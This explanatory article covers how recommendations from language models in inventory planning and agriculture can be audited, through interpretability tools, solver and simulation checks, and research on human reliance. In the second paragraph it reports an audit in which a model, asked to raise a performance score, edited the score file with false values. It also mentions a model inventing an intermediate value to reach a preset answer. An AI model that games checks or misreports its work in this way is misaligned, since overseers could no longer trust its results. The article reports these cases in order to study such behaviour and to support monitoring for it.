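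Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a prompt that asks for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model answers 8, and partway through its computation the lens shows "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. They call the collection of such patterns a workspace, after a theory of human consciousness, because many parts of the model can use its contents. The workspace holds a few dozen concepts at a time and makes up less than a tenth of the model's activity. When the researchers removed it, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its multi-step reasoning collapsed.

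An observer can therefore read some of the model's judgements before it states them, or even if it never states them. In one test, a user mentioned in passing that their pain had gone after a dose of Tylenol. While the model was still reading the message, the lens showed "safe" when the dose was 1,000 mg, and "dangerous" and "WARNING" when it was 8,000 mg. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. As it wrote the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". A similar reading would be useful to a firm whose ordering model made up a demand figure.

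The 180 would be harder to explain this way. The lens might show "delay", "promotion" and "shortage", but a flat list doesn't show how the concepts relate or that the delay accounts for 30 units. The lens reads only concepts that have a one-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues report that some readings make no sense to them. A word in the list may also have no bearing on the output. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was working on a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it continued the passage in perfect Spanish. Well-practised processing seems to bypass the workspace, and the researchers can't predict which tasks will use it. Nobody has shown whether choosing an order quantity does.

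Most of this evidence comes from the company that makes the models. However, according to Anthropic, Neel Nanda, who leads language-model interpretability at Google DeepMind, replicated part of the findings on a model with public weights.

### What stands between these methods and an operator

A planner who uses a hosted model can't apply any of the internal methods to it, because the provider returns only text and doesn't share the weights. Anthropic (2025) has released software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weights models, and code for the Jacobian lens is also public. A firm that runs its own open-weights model could try both, but the results would not explain an order recommended by a hosted model.

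Labour is the next obstacle. A trained researcher can usually see the overall picture in a successful graph within one to two hours, before any follow-up tests, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. At those rates, a firm with 100 products would spend 100 to 200 hours a week on the graphs and understand perhaps 25 of its orders. Even that is optimistic, because Anthropic estimates a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, and an ordering prompt with demand history, rules and emails is far longer. If the model also writes a reasoning trace, the graph for the final "180" might show only that the model copied the number from the trace, and the researcher would have to start again from an earlier point.

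Coverage matters more to an auditor than speed. Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does, and Lindsey and colleagues say there is a very significant likelihood that their method would miss computation important for safety. So a graph can reveal that the model relied on something improper, but a graph that shows nothing improper is poor evidence that it didn't.

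The most basic limitation is that identifying a feature does not give the firm a reason it can act on. Suppose a graph showed that a "late delivery" feature had raised the probability of "180". The planner would still not know what length of delay the model had used, or what weights it had given to lost sales and holding costs. There is no established procedure for recovering such quantities from a model's features. To develop one, researchers would have to show, over many orders, that changing a feature by a known amount changes the order quantity predictably.

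Nobody seems to have traced a language model's operational recommendations to its inputs or internal computations. Searches of preprints on inventory, the newsvendor problem and farming found no use of input attribution or mechanistic interpretability on such advice, but the searches did not cover control rooms. The published uses of sparse autoencoders listed in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) are in other fields, including protein models and medical imaging. The closest match, *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), gave LLMs the newsvendor problem but studied only their orders. By default, these orders clustered near the best quantity, whereas Liu and colleagues found large errors on the same kind of problem. The models in these two studies would be good candidates for interpretability work, which could show what the better ones do differently.

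### The case for expecting progress

Researchers in the field expect these obstacles to shrink. Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone that they will probably replace, and regard its results as a lower bound on what such tools can do. They also argue that people will find it harder to guess how more capable models work, so methods that find mechanisms nobody thought to look for will become more valuable. Several of their findings surprised them. In one, the model started from an answer it was supposed to reach and worked backwards, inventing an intermediate value to fit. A planner who mentions in the prompt that she was thinking of about 180 therefore has reason to check whether the model may have worked backwards from her number.

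One kind of reading already takes less effort. In 2025, an expert needed hours to read a graph. The 2026 lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer once someone has computed *J*, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest running it on large numbers of transcripts to select those a person should review. Anthropic also expects AI assistance to help people understand longer computations.

This is good evidence that monitoring will take fewer resources, but weaker evidence that planners will get reasons for recommendations. The lens takes few resources partly because it omits the connections between concepts that make a graph informative. Lindsey and colleagues also report that even simple answers involve an enormous number of interacting causes. If that complexity is in the model itself, a better instrument will show it but not reduce it. The developers mainly want to catch deception and hidden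 goals, and a single word such as "manipulation" can be enough to start an investigation, whereas a planner needs a quantity and a justification for it.

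## Putting the decision in a part that can be checked

A firm can avoid many of these difficulties by using a solver, a crop simulation, a list of vetted facts or a human expert to determine the recommendation, while the language model handles the surrounding text. An auditor then doesn't need to examine the language model's internal workings. But the language model usually still affects the answer, for example by turning the planner's sentence into a problem the solver can compute.

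### From a question to a constraint

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* describes OptiGuide, Microsoft's system for answering planners' what-if questions. Its example is a coffee company with three suppliers, two roasteries and three shops. The solver chooses the shipments that minimise the total cost of buying, roasting and transport while meeting each shop's demand and staying within each supplier's capacity. In the cheapest plan, roastery 2 gets its beans from suppliers 1 and 2.

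A planner asks what would happen if supplier 1 could not ship to roastery 2.

1. A program adds some example questions, each with the matching code, and sends everything to the LLM.
2. The LLM writes a line of code that adds a constraint, *x*(supplier 1, roastery 2) = 0, where *x* is the quantity shipped on that route.
3. Another program checks the code. If it finds a fault, it asks the LLM for a correction or shows the planner an error message.
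4. The solver solves the whole problem again with the extra constraint.
5. The LLM reads the solver's output and tells the planner how the new plan and its cost compare with the old ones.

If the old plan cost 2,400 and the new plan, with a constraint that rules out the route, costs 2,500, the route saves the company 100. That is a sound reason for using the route, and anyone with the same data can confirm the saving by running the solver with and without the constraint. Only the constraint differs between the two runs, so it must account for the difference in cost.

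The solver cannot show whether the constraint was what the planner meant. The paper gives the example of a planner who asks whether a delivery of servers can arrive "fifteen days earlier". She might mean earlier than today, than the planned date or than the deadline, and the solver would give a correct answer to each version. The researchers also saw code that ran smoothly but was completely wrong, for instance because of errors in matching names. If the code blocks shipments from "Supplier-1" but the firm appears in the data as "supplier1", the constraint may have no effect. The solver would then return the old plan, and the LLM would report that losing the supplier adds no cost.

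The same thing can happen with the planner's order. Suppose she asks how much to order after the supplier warns of a one-week delay. If the LLM lengthens the delivery time from three weeks to four, the base-stock rule gives 238. But if the warning concerned only a shipment already on its way, which will still arrive before today's order, the delivery time should stay at three weeks and the rule gives 134. An auditor could then reproduce the 238 exactly even though it is the wrong order.

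To measure how often the translation succeeds, the researchers wrote question templates for five planning problems, each with a known correct answer, and had an LLM reword some of the questions. They sorted similar questions into groups, usually of 10 to 30, and counted a group as passed only if every answer was right. With ten worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 passed 93 per cent of groups when the examples came from the same group as the question. It passed 80 to 84 per cent when they came from other groups, and 59 per cent with no examples.

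Newer models would probably score higher. But a question made from a template has one correct translation by design, so the test is little guide to how models handle ambiguous questions like the one about the servers. However well a model translates, it can resolve that ambiguity only by detecting it and asking the user what they meant.

### The same design in daily use

Microsoft's deployed system is right about 90 per cent of the time, so a planner who asks 20 questions a week gets about two wrong answers. A failure that produces an error message does little harm, but a wrong cost in a fluent sentence could lead her to change a good plan.

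Simchi-Levi and colleagues estimate that the system saves planners about 23 per cent of the time they spend investigating the plan, and say that answers now take minutes instead of days. Both can be true if much of the planners' work involves questions that the system doesn't handle. Microsoft started with only the most common what-if questions, shows planners which types the system supports, and monitors accuracy as it adds more. These precautions are sensible because GPT-4 did much worse on unfamiliar types of question.

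Simchi-Levi and colleagues give another example of an ambiguous question, "Can we utilize factory F better?" "Better" could mean cheaper, faster or steadier production, and each meaning leads to a different decision. They suggest training users to ask precise questions or having the LLM ask for clarification.

They are more cautious about letting an LLM write the entire mathematical model. In their experience, it could model simple supply chains but not complex industrial ones, and they write that the tools to validate such a model don't yet exist. An engineer can read one added constraint and see whether it matches the question. With a whole model, the engineer would also have to notice any constraint that the LLM had left out.

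### Writing up the solver's answer

Errors can also enter after the solver has finished. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a system for moving stock between a retailer's distribution centres. LLM agents interpret requests and edit the settings, a solver decides the transfers, and an LLM writes a report suited to the reader's role. For the test, Venkatachalam created a shortage at one of five centres. According to the LLM's report, transfers from the other four resolved the shortage and saved $394,734.

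The figures don't obviously support this. The projected shortfall reached 1,141 units, but the transfers totalled 294. Unless the two figures count different things, most of the shortage remained. The saving comes to about $1,343 for each unit moved and consists mainly of avoided shortage penalties. Whoever set up the solver chose the size of those penalties, so the saving is only as realistic as that choice.

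The confident tone may come from the LLM's instructions, which were to describe how the transfers resolved the shortages and to report savings only where the cost had fallen. An LLM that followed them would describe a success even if the transfers had achieved little. A second LLM reviews the material that goes into the prompt, but Venkatachalam reports no test of the finished summaries. A firm could reduce the risk of a misleading summary by having ordinary software copy the important figures, including any remaining shortage, straight from the solver into a fixed table above the LLM's text.

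### Trying the advice on a simulated crop

Farm advice rarely comes from a solver, because nobody can write down exactly how a crop responds to everything a farmer does. Crop scientists instead build simulations such as the widely used APSIM, which calculates day by day how a crop grows and how water and nutrients move through the soil. *Agri-SAGE* (Balasubramaniam, Charan and colleagues, 2026) used APSIM to check an LLM's plans for growing maize in Mandya, a semi-arid district in southern India.

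The LLM reads local farming guidance and research papers, then proposes a sowing date, fertiliser, irrigation and other work for the season. APSIM simulates the crop and returns its yield and how short it was of water and nitrogen. The LLM uses these results to revise the plan up to four times. Over ten simulated seasons, the region's standard plan averaged 8,110 kg per hectare. The LLM's plans averaged between 9,002 and 9,262 kg per hectare, depending on which of three prompting methods was used.

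In the drought year of 2019, the standard plan called for sowing in mid-June, so the crop reached its most sensitive stage when the drought was worst. With one prompting method, the LLM's first plan had the same problem. After the APSIM simulation showed severe water stress, the LLM added mulch to keep moisture in the soil and changed the fertiliser, and the yield reached 8,168 kg, against 7,022 kg for the standard plan. An agronomist can check this account by rerunning the simulation with and without the mulch, without needing to know why the LLM chose it.

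The size of the improvement is less convincing. *Agri-SCHOLAR* (Charan, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, points out that the earlier system refined its plans using the weather of the entire season, which no farmer knows at sowing. Yield was also the only goal, so when one version of the system spread 5,000 kg of manure per hectare in 2019, the cost of the manure didn't count against it. Balasubramaniam and colleagues acknowledge that the plans still need testing in real fields.

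The follow-up system gives advice every week, using the weather so far, a simulated seven-day forecast and the rest of the season from a similar past year. The LLM now sets only the range of doses that would be sensible at that stage of growth, and a search program tries doses within that range in APSIM and picks the most profitable. Over 11 seasons, simulated yields averaged 15 per cent above those of the standard plan for irrigated crops and 22 per cent above for unirrigated crops. APSIM was used both to choose the doses and to score the results, so a fault in it could inflate these gains without anyone noticing.

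The weekly messages give reasons that a farmer can check. In one season, the system advised a single irrigation in week 6 because the soil was becoming too dry for the crop's stage of growth. In week 8 it advised none, despite a dry spell of 23 days, because the soil still held enough water, which a farmer could check by digging a hole.

### Vetted facts and cited sources

Many farmers' questions need a fact rather than a plan for the season. Digital Green's chatbot has answered more than 1.5 million of them, too many for an agronomist to approve each reply. Singh and colleagues therefore had experts check answers in advance, then broke 11,966 approved answers into 110,723 short facts, such as a urea dose of 60 kg per hectare 21 days after transplanting rice.

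The team trained an LLM on these facts, so when a farmer asks a question, it generates a list of facts without looking them up. A second LLM turns the list into a friendly reply. After training, GPT-4o mini gave 50.3 per cent of the facts in the experts' answers, up from 26.2 per cent, but the share of its statements that matched an expert fact fell from 64.3 to 53.3 per cent.

The trained model therefore leaves out less, but nearly half of what it states has no match in the experts' answer. Some of those statements may be sound advice that the experts didn't mention. The farmer can't tell which, because training changes the model's weights and leaves no link from a sentence in the reply to the fact behind it. Nobody has vetted the reply, although the experts vetted the training material. On 200 questions about pesticides, the full system contradicted the experts in about 3 cases and untrained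 models did so in about 6, too few to show a reliable difference.

Singh and colleagues recommend retrieval-augmented generation when users need to trace advice to its source. A program searches a collection of documents and puts the most relevant passages in the prompt, and the LLM answers from them, often with citations. An auditor can then open any cited document, which is an advantage over relying on facts stored in the model's weights.

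But a citation can lead to a genuine document that doesn't support the advice. Suppose a leaflet tells farmers to mix 0.5 ml of an insecticide into each litre of water, and the chatbot recommends 5 ml and cites the leaflet. The link works and the leaflet covers the right product and pest, but the chatbot's dose is ten times too high. Singh and colleagues use these two doses as an example of a dangerous contradiction.

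Other mismatches are harder to spot. The document may apply to a different place, since advice on rice pests differs between Bihar in India and western Kenya. It may be out of date, because pesticide approvals and pest resistance can change within one to three years. The LLM may also drop a condition, turning "apply after rain if the soil is moist" into "apply after rain". Even a citation that fully supports the advice doesn't prove that the advice came from it, because the model may have generated the dose from its training and then attached a suitable reference.

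A firm can measure how well citations support the claims in a model's answers by having someone check a sample of answers against their sources. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, eight of which carry one citation each, and six of those citations support their claim. A seller could truthfully advertise that 75 per cent of the citations are good, but only 60 per cent of the claims have support.

Agreement with retrieved documents is also a poor measure of correctness. After training, GPT-4o mini's score for agreement with the documents fell from 0.81 to 0.76, while its combined score against the experts' facts rose from 37.2 to 51.8 per cent. Singh and colleagues suggest that the documents are the wrong standard for specialised farm advice. An auditor who looked only at agreement with them would have chosen the model as it was before training, which scored lower against the experts' facts.

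### A nitrogen ceiling, an LLM and an agronomist

*Grower-in-the-loop AI for Deployable Precision Fertilisation in Sustainable Agriculture* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these safeguards in a system for fertilising English winter wheat. A statistical model sets the season's total nitrogen, an LLM reschedules the doses when the original schedule can't be followed, and an agronomist reviews every change.

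At sowing, the statistical model predicts the yield at three nitrogen rates from the soil, the previous crop, the wheat variety and the weather. It fits a curve through them:

*Y*(*N*) = *a r*^*N* + *b*(1 − *r*^*N*) + *cN*, with *r* = 0.9945.

*Y* is the yield in tonnes per hectare and *N* is the nitrogen in kilograms per hectare. The program then raises *N* until another kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as the extra grain is worth. If *a* = 4, *b* = 9 and *c* = −0.005, and a kilogram of nitrogen costs as much as 5 kg of grain, the best rate is about 184 kg per hectare. If the price of nitrogen doubled, the best rate would be about 110 kg per hectare. Before issuing a rate, the researchers' program also pulls the predicted curve towards the long-run average and shifts the result.

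An auditor can repeat all this because the model gives identical results each time, but that doesn't make the ceiling right. Over 53 seasons of records from a long-running experiment, the raw recommendation typically lost 0.13 tonnes of grain per hectare compared with the best possible rate, but it lost 2 to 3 tonnes per hectare in 2002 and 2022. Adjusting the recommendation towards the average reduced the typical loss, though not by a statistically significant amount.

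Between February and May, growers described their problems in ordinary language. Gemini 3 Pro received the current plan, the grower's message and a summary of the weather, and proposed new doses. It could lower the season's total but not raise it, and it had to stay within any limit the grower set on a single dose. The agronomist then confirmed, changed or rejected the proposal.

The system ran for one season on two commercial farms and in two field trials, C1 and C2. The researchers logged 18 triggers for a change. Six were weather delays, such as waterlogged fields in February. Four concerned machinery, four concerned costs and three concerned grain protein. Those 17 were practical constraints that the statistical model could not represent.

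The remaining trigger was an error by the LLM. Millers typically want wheat with 13 per cent protein, which usually requires nitrogen late in the season, while wheat for animal feed has no such requirement. The LLM treated a farm growing milling wheat as if it grew feed wheat. The agronomist caught the mistake, and the plan went back to its earlier form the same day.

The two trials compared the adjusted plan with the usual practice of the company that managed the farms. Each figure comes from four plots.

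| Trial | Plan | Nitrogen (kg/ha) | Yield (t/ha) | Grain protein (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Adjusted | 220 | 6.28 | 12.90 |
| C1 | Usual practice | 290 | 6.14 | 13.33 |
| C2 | Adjusted | 210 | 6.72 | 14.16 |
| C2 | Usual practice | 240 | 6.90 | 13.90 |

The adjusted plan used 24 per cent less nitrogen at C1 and 12.5 per cent less at C2, with no significant difference in yield. Wang and colleagues note that they did not test for equivalence, so this doesn't show that the yields were equal. Judging from their reported significance levels, the true difference in yield could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of about 1.2 tonnes per hectare to a gain of about 1.5 at C1, and from a loss of about 1.1 to a gain of about 0.7 at C2. Losing a tonne per hectare would matter a great deal to a grower who harvests less than seven.

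C1 was also an easy test, because every nitrogen rate from 50 kg upwards gave a yield statistically indistinguishable from the best. Protein did not differ significantly in either trial, but at C1 the adjusted plan averaged slightly below the 13 per cent that millers want, and usual practice averaged slightly above it.

The trials can't show what the LLM contributed, because neither included plots that followed the original plan unchanged or plots where the agronomist rescheduled the doses without an LLM. The previous year, the unadjusted plan had lowered protein in all five trials, significantly in four. That suggests the adjustments helped, but the fields, the nitrogen savings and the usual practice all differed between the years.

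### Whether one checkable part makes the whole auditable

The wheat error shows that a recommendation is not fully auditable just because it has to pass through a part that anyone can check, though people who favour these designs can argue that it is. Every response in the log, including the mistaken one, kept to the season's nitrogen total, so software that enforced this ceiling would have approved the mistaken proposal. That proposal was wrong because of what the farm grew and who would buy the grain, which the ceiling did not cover.

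A similar ceiling on the planner's orders would have the same weakness. If the firm lets an LLM order up to 200 units, an order of 180 passes. An order of zero also passes, though it would leave the firm about 100 units short of average demand, at a cost of 4 for each lost sale. The ceiling is still useful because it limits overstocking.

Adding the missing rule can fix a particular error, and firms should do this for the mistakes they catch. For milling wheat, the software could require a minimum late dose. But somebody has to think of the rule or suffer the mistake first, and the software also needs a record of which farms grow milling wheat.

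Simulations have this problem too. When Charan and colleagues replaced the LLM's weekly limits with looser, fixed ones, simulated yield rose by 2.1 per cent and profit by 2.5 per cent. But the looser version included a dose of 190 kg of nitrogen per hectare at planting, which young maize can't take up and rain can wash away. Neither APSIM nor the profit formula had a rule about whether a dose suited the crop's stage of growth.

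In one season, with no upper limits, the search program applied 6,062 kg of nitrogen per hectare and about six metres of water in the first week. It predicted a healthy profit, but the simulated farm made a loss under the actual weather. An LLM supplied the limits that prevented this. In this design the simulation checks the LLM's advice, but the LLM also has to keep the search program from exploiting gaps in the simulation, so an auditor needs to examine both.

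The argument therefore doesn't hold for the whole recommendation, but these designs still make an audit much easier. When an LLM turns an email into "delivery time: four weeks, all orders", the auditor has a short statement to compare with the email, which she lacks when the LLM picks 180 by itself. The planner can make the same comparison before the solver runs, provided the software shows her the statement and prompts her to confirm that it is what she meant. She can do this by knowing her supplier, without knowing anything about language models.

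Some errors will still reach the human reviewer. The agronomist caught the feed-wheat mistake because they knew something that wasn't built into the ceiling. But one caught error doesn't show how many others got through. The log would look the same if the LLM had made five such mistakes and the agronomist had missed four. A firm can estimate the miss rate by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the review queue and withdrawing any that the reviewer approves. Twenty test proposals would be a start, but a reviewer who caught all 20 could still be missing as many as 14 per cent of errors.

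## What it means to trust a recommendation appropriately

However well a firm designs its system, someone like the agronomist in the wheat trials still has to accept or reject its recommendations. Psychologists and engineers studied this choice in pilots and plant operators long before LLMs existed, and most of the terms used to describe it come from their work.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, treat trust as an attitude, a person's expectation that an agent, such as a machine, will help them achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They argue that this attitude guides reliance, which is a behavior, when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. People reading an LLM's answer are usually in this position.

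How much people trust a system often differs from how much they rely on it. Suppose a road closes and a dispatcher has ten minutes to reroute a dozen lorries. She thinks the routing system is poor, but she follows its plan because she has no time to make her own. A farmer says in a survey that his chatbot is excellent and reads its fertiliser plan every spring, but then applies the rate his father used. Their answers to a questionnaire about trust would suggest that the farmer is at greater risk from bad advice, but only the dispatcher would act on it.

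*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire tended to follow an AI's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for only about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations.

Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. Following a wrong recommendation is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance. Lee and See call similar failures misuse and disuse. They also point out that reliance can be a matter of degree. A planner who had in mind an order of 134 units and reads a recommendation of 180 may order 157, halfway between the two.

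### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Software vendors can easily count how often users accept recommendations, but they can learn little from that count about whether users rely on the recommendations appropriately. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right, and two operators each accept 80. Operator A chooses at random, so on average she accepts 64 right ones and 16 wrong ones. Operator B accepts 75 right ones and 5 wrong ones.

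| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Right advice accepted | 64/80 = 80% | 75/80 = 93.75% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 16/20 = 80% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Accepted advice that is wrong | 16/80 = 20% | 5/80 = 6.25% |

Operator A handles 68 recommendations correctly, accepting 64 right ones and rejecting 4 wrong ones. She would do better by accepting every recommendation, which would raise her total to 80. Operator B handles 90 correctly.

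The last row matters most to a manager responsible for the results, but it depends on the system as well as the operator. If 95 of the 100 recommendations were right, only 5 per cent of the advice that A accepted at random would be wrong, and she would look better than B without having become more skilled. To judge the operator, the manager should compare the two middle rows, which are equal for anyone who accepts at random.

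Records of real use usually provide evidence for only the first row of the table. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 exchanges in which a user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from a chatbot. Users visibly checked or challenged 28.7 per cent of the answers and carried on without comment after the rest. The transcripts don't show how many of the accepted answers were right, or whether users later looked something up elsewhere.

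Combining the two middle rows into a single score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), such a score was a few percentage points higher when the advice came with explanations, but participants overrode wrong advice no more often (37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without).

### Recording the operator's own answer first

Even separate rates for right and wrong advice can flatter an operator. If she was going to order 180 anyway, she accepts the recommendation of 180 without relying on it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore ask people for their own answer, show them the advice, and then ask for a final answer. They ignore the cases where the person and the system agreed from the start, and calculate two measures from the rest:

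- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose operator B had written down her own answers before she saw the 100 recommendations.

| B's own answer | Advice | Cases | What B did | Right in the end |
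|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Kept her answer | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switched in 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Kept her answer in 6 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Followed the advice in 1, kept her own wrong answer in 9 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15/20, or 75 per cent, and her relative self-reliance is 6/10, or 60 per cent. Both are lower than we would expect from the earlier figures. She accepted 93.75 per cent of the right advice mainly because she already agreed with most of it, and she made the right decision in only 6 of the 15 cases where she rejected a wrong recommendation.

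Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Among participants who received advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6 per cent and relative self-reliance was 71.9 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues take the second figure as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice.

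People kept a right answer against wrong advice 71.9 per cent of the time (relative self-reliance) and switched from a wrong answer to right advice 29.6 per cent of the time (relative AI reliance). Together, these figures suggest that people could barely tell good advice from bad. There were only two possible answers, so they switched to wrong advice the other 28.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice. Someone who switched at random in 30 per cent of disagreements would score 70 per cent for relative self-reliance and 30 per cent for relative AI reliance. With two possible answers, the measures therefore show an ability to tell good advice from bad only if they add up to clearly more than 100 per cent. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and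 lowered relative self-reliance, as would happen if people simply switched more often.

Readers who compare studies also have to check the terminology. According to the review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), switching from a wrong answer to correct AI advice counts as "correct AI reliance" under one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" under another. The review also reports little research on whether such measures are valid across fields.

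### Decisions in sequence

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures treat each case separately, but an operator's decisions usually affect the next ones. Suppose the promotion has no effect and the delivery comes on time, so that 134 was the right order. Ordering 134 would bring the planner's inventory position to 434, average demand would reduce it to 334 by the following week, and the next order under the rule would be 100 units. If she accepted 180 instead, the position a week later would be 380 and the next order would be 54.

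If the planner writes down 54 as her own answer in the second week, it is a sensible answer to a situation that the first recommendation created, but it no longer shows what she would have done without the system. The firm also can't work out the cost of the first mistake without knowing what she ordered next. If she orders 54, the surplus lasts about a week and costs about 46 to hold. If she follows another recommendation that is too high, the firm pays to hold the surplus for longer.

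Researchers can also assess trust by comparing whole runs of decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did this in a quiz tournament. AI teammates could answer some questions unprompted, and a wrong answer lost the team points, but the human players could mute an AI for the rest of a game. The researchers estimated what each team would have scored with different muting choices. Eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have by leaving their AIs on throughout. The teams achieved 79 per cent of the best possible gain, but they usually muted too late.

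A firm can make a similar estimate for stock by replaying the same demand with the planner's own orders, but a farmer would need comparable plots managed without the system.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far, following wrong advice and rejecting right advice have counted equally. In practice one is often much more expensive. Let *C*w be the cost of following a wrong recommendation and *C*r the cost of rejecting a right one, each compared with making the better choice. If the recommendation has a probability *p* of being right, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*C*w on average and rejecting it costs *pC*r. Accepting is cheaper when

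*p* > *C*w/(*C*w + *C*r).

If the two costs are equal, the operator should accept anything more likely right than wrong. If following wrong advice costs 9,000 and rejecting right advice costs 1,000, the threshold is 9,000/10,000, or 0.9. The total cost over the 100 recommendations then looks like this:

| | Costs of 9,000 and 1,000 | Both costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 180,000 | 20,000 |
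| Reject everything | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Operator A | 160,000 | 32,000 |
| Operator B | 50,000 | 10,000 |

With unequal costs, a system that is right 80 per cent of the time falls below the threshold, so an operator who can't tell its good advice from its bad should ignore it. Operator B can still benefit from the same system because 93.75 per cent of the advice she accepts is right. Her advantage depends on the system's errors being recognisable. As Schemmer and colleagues note, if errors are random, the operator should either always follow the system or never follow it, whichever performs better on average.

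The threshold can also be low. For the planner's order of 180, holding unwanted units would cost 46 and lost sales would cost 184. Her threshold is 46/(46 + 184), or 0.2, so she should accept 180 even if she thinks it is probably too high. The critical fractile of 0.8 comes from the same two costs.

To judge fairly whether an operator relied on a recommendation appropriately, a researcher has to consider what the operator could have known and what each mistake would have cost. Suppose a recommendation has an 85 per cent chance of being right, and the costs justify accepting it only above 90 per cent. The operator should reject it, but a researcher who looked only at the outcome would record under-reliance in 85 cases out of 100. The operator may also be able to check the recommendation before deciding. Suppose it has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and wrongly accepting it would cost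 9,000 while wrongly rejecting it would cost 1,000. Rejecting it then costs 800 on average, so a phone call that settled the question would be worth up to 800.

### Calibrated models and calibrated trust

The threshold is useful only if the operator has some idea how likely the recommendation is to be right. A model can supply an estimate, and it is calibrated if its estimates match its results, so that about 90 per cent of the recommendations it marks as "90 per cent sure" are right. Calibrated trust is a property of the user rather than the model. Wischnewski et al. (2023) define it as a match between how trustworthy a system seems to the user and how trustworthy it is.

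A model can be calibrated without its user's trust being calibrated, and vice versa. A planner may ignore a calibrated model's confidence figures and accept every recommendation. Another planner's trust may be calibrated even though her model is overconfident, because she has learned that it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it reports 95 per cent confidence.

A calibrated model may also fail to help an operator decide which recommendations to accept. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time could attach "80 per cent sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but those ratings would not help the operator identify the 20 wrong answers in every 100.

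*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how this can happen with real users. In the study, 210 people read recorded exchanges in which an AI picked puzzle pieces based on a partner's description, and judged whether its picks were right. When they saw only the AI's usual messages, they accepted 78 per cent of the wrong moves and were no better than chance at telling right moves from wrong. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and an expression of doubt on moves they knew to be wrong, participants accepted 36 per cent of the wrong moves and still accepted 74 per cent of the right ones.

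No real system can identify in advance which of its moves are wrong. When the researchers placed expressions of doubt according to the model's own uncertainty, participants deferred to them but did not make better decisions. The model's confidence estimates were fairly well calibrated, at least compared with the raw probabilities behind its choices, but its uncertainty signal was only slightly better than chance at identifying errors.

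### Whether people and AI do better together

Operator B got 81 of 100 answers right. She would have got 70 without the system, and the system got 80 without her. This is complementarity, where a person and a system together do better than either does alone. She beat the system by only one answer, even though she rejected three-quarters of its bad advice.

Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as any pattern of reliance that produces complementarity. This seems too strict. If a system were right 99 per cent of the time and nobody could spot its errors, the best policy would be to always follow it. An operator who did so would match the system but not beat it, so her reliance would not be appropriate by this definition.

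Complementarity is hard to achieve. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. *AutoAnalysis*, which the same researchers published in October 2026, covers experiments with generative AI, which includes LLMs. Both papers express results as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations.

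| Average result of person and AI together | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with the person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. Results varied widely in both analyses, so some combinations did outperform both the person and the AI alone.

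In the 2024 analysis, the effect of combining people and AI depended heavily on which did better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both (+0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, and together they reached 90 per cent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent and the AI 73 per cent, but together they scored 69 per cent. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The combination also did worse on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options (−0.27) than on tasks where they created something (+0.19, not significantly different from zero).

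The 2026 figures need more caution. AI agents found the papers and extracted the results, and people made only small checks. Relatively few of the 420 papers tested the AI alone, so the comparison with the better of the person or the AI working alone is based on 54 experiments. Excluding the eight outliers shrinks the deficit from −0.35 to −0.20. In this newer set, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments may explain the difference.

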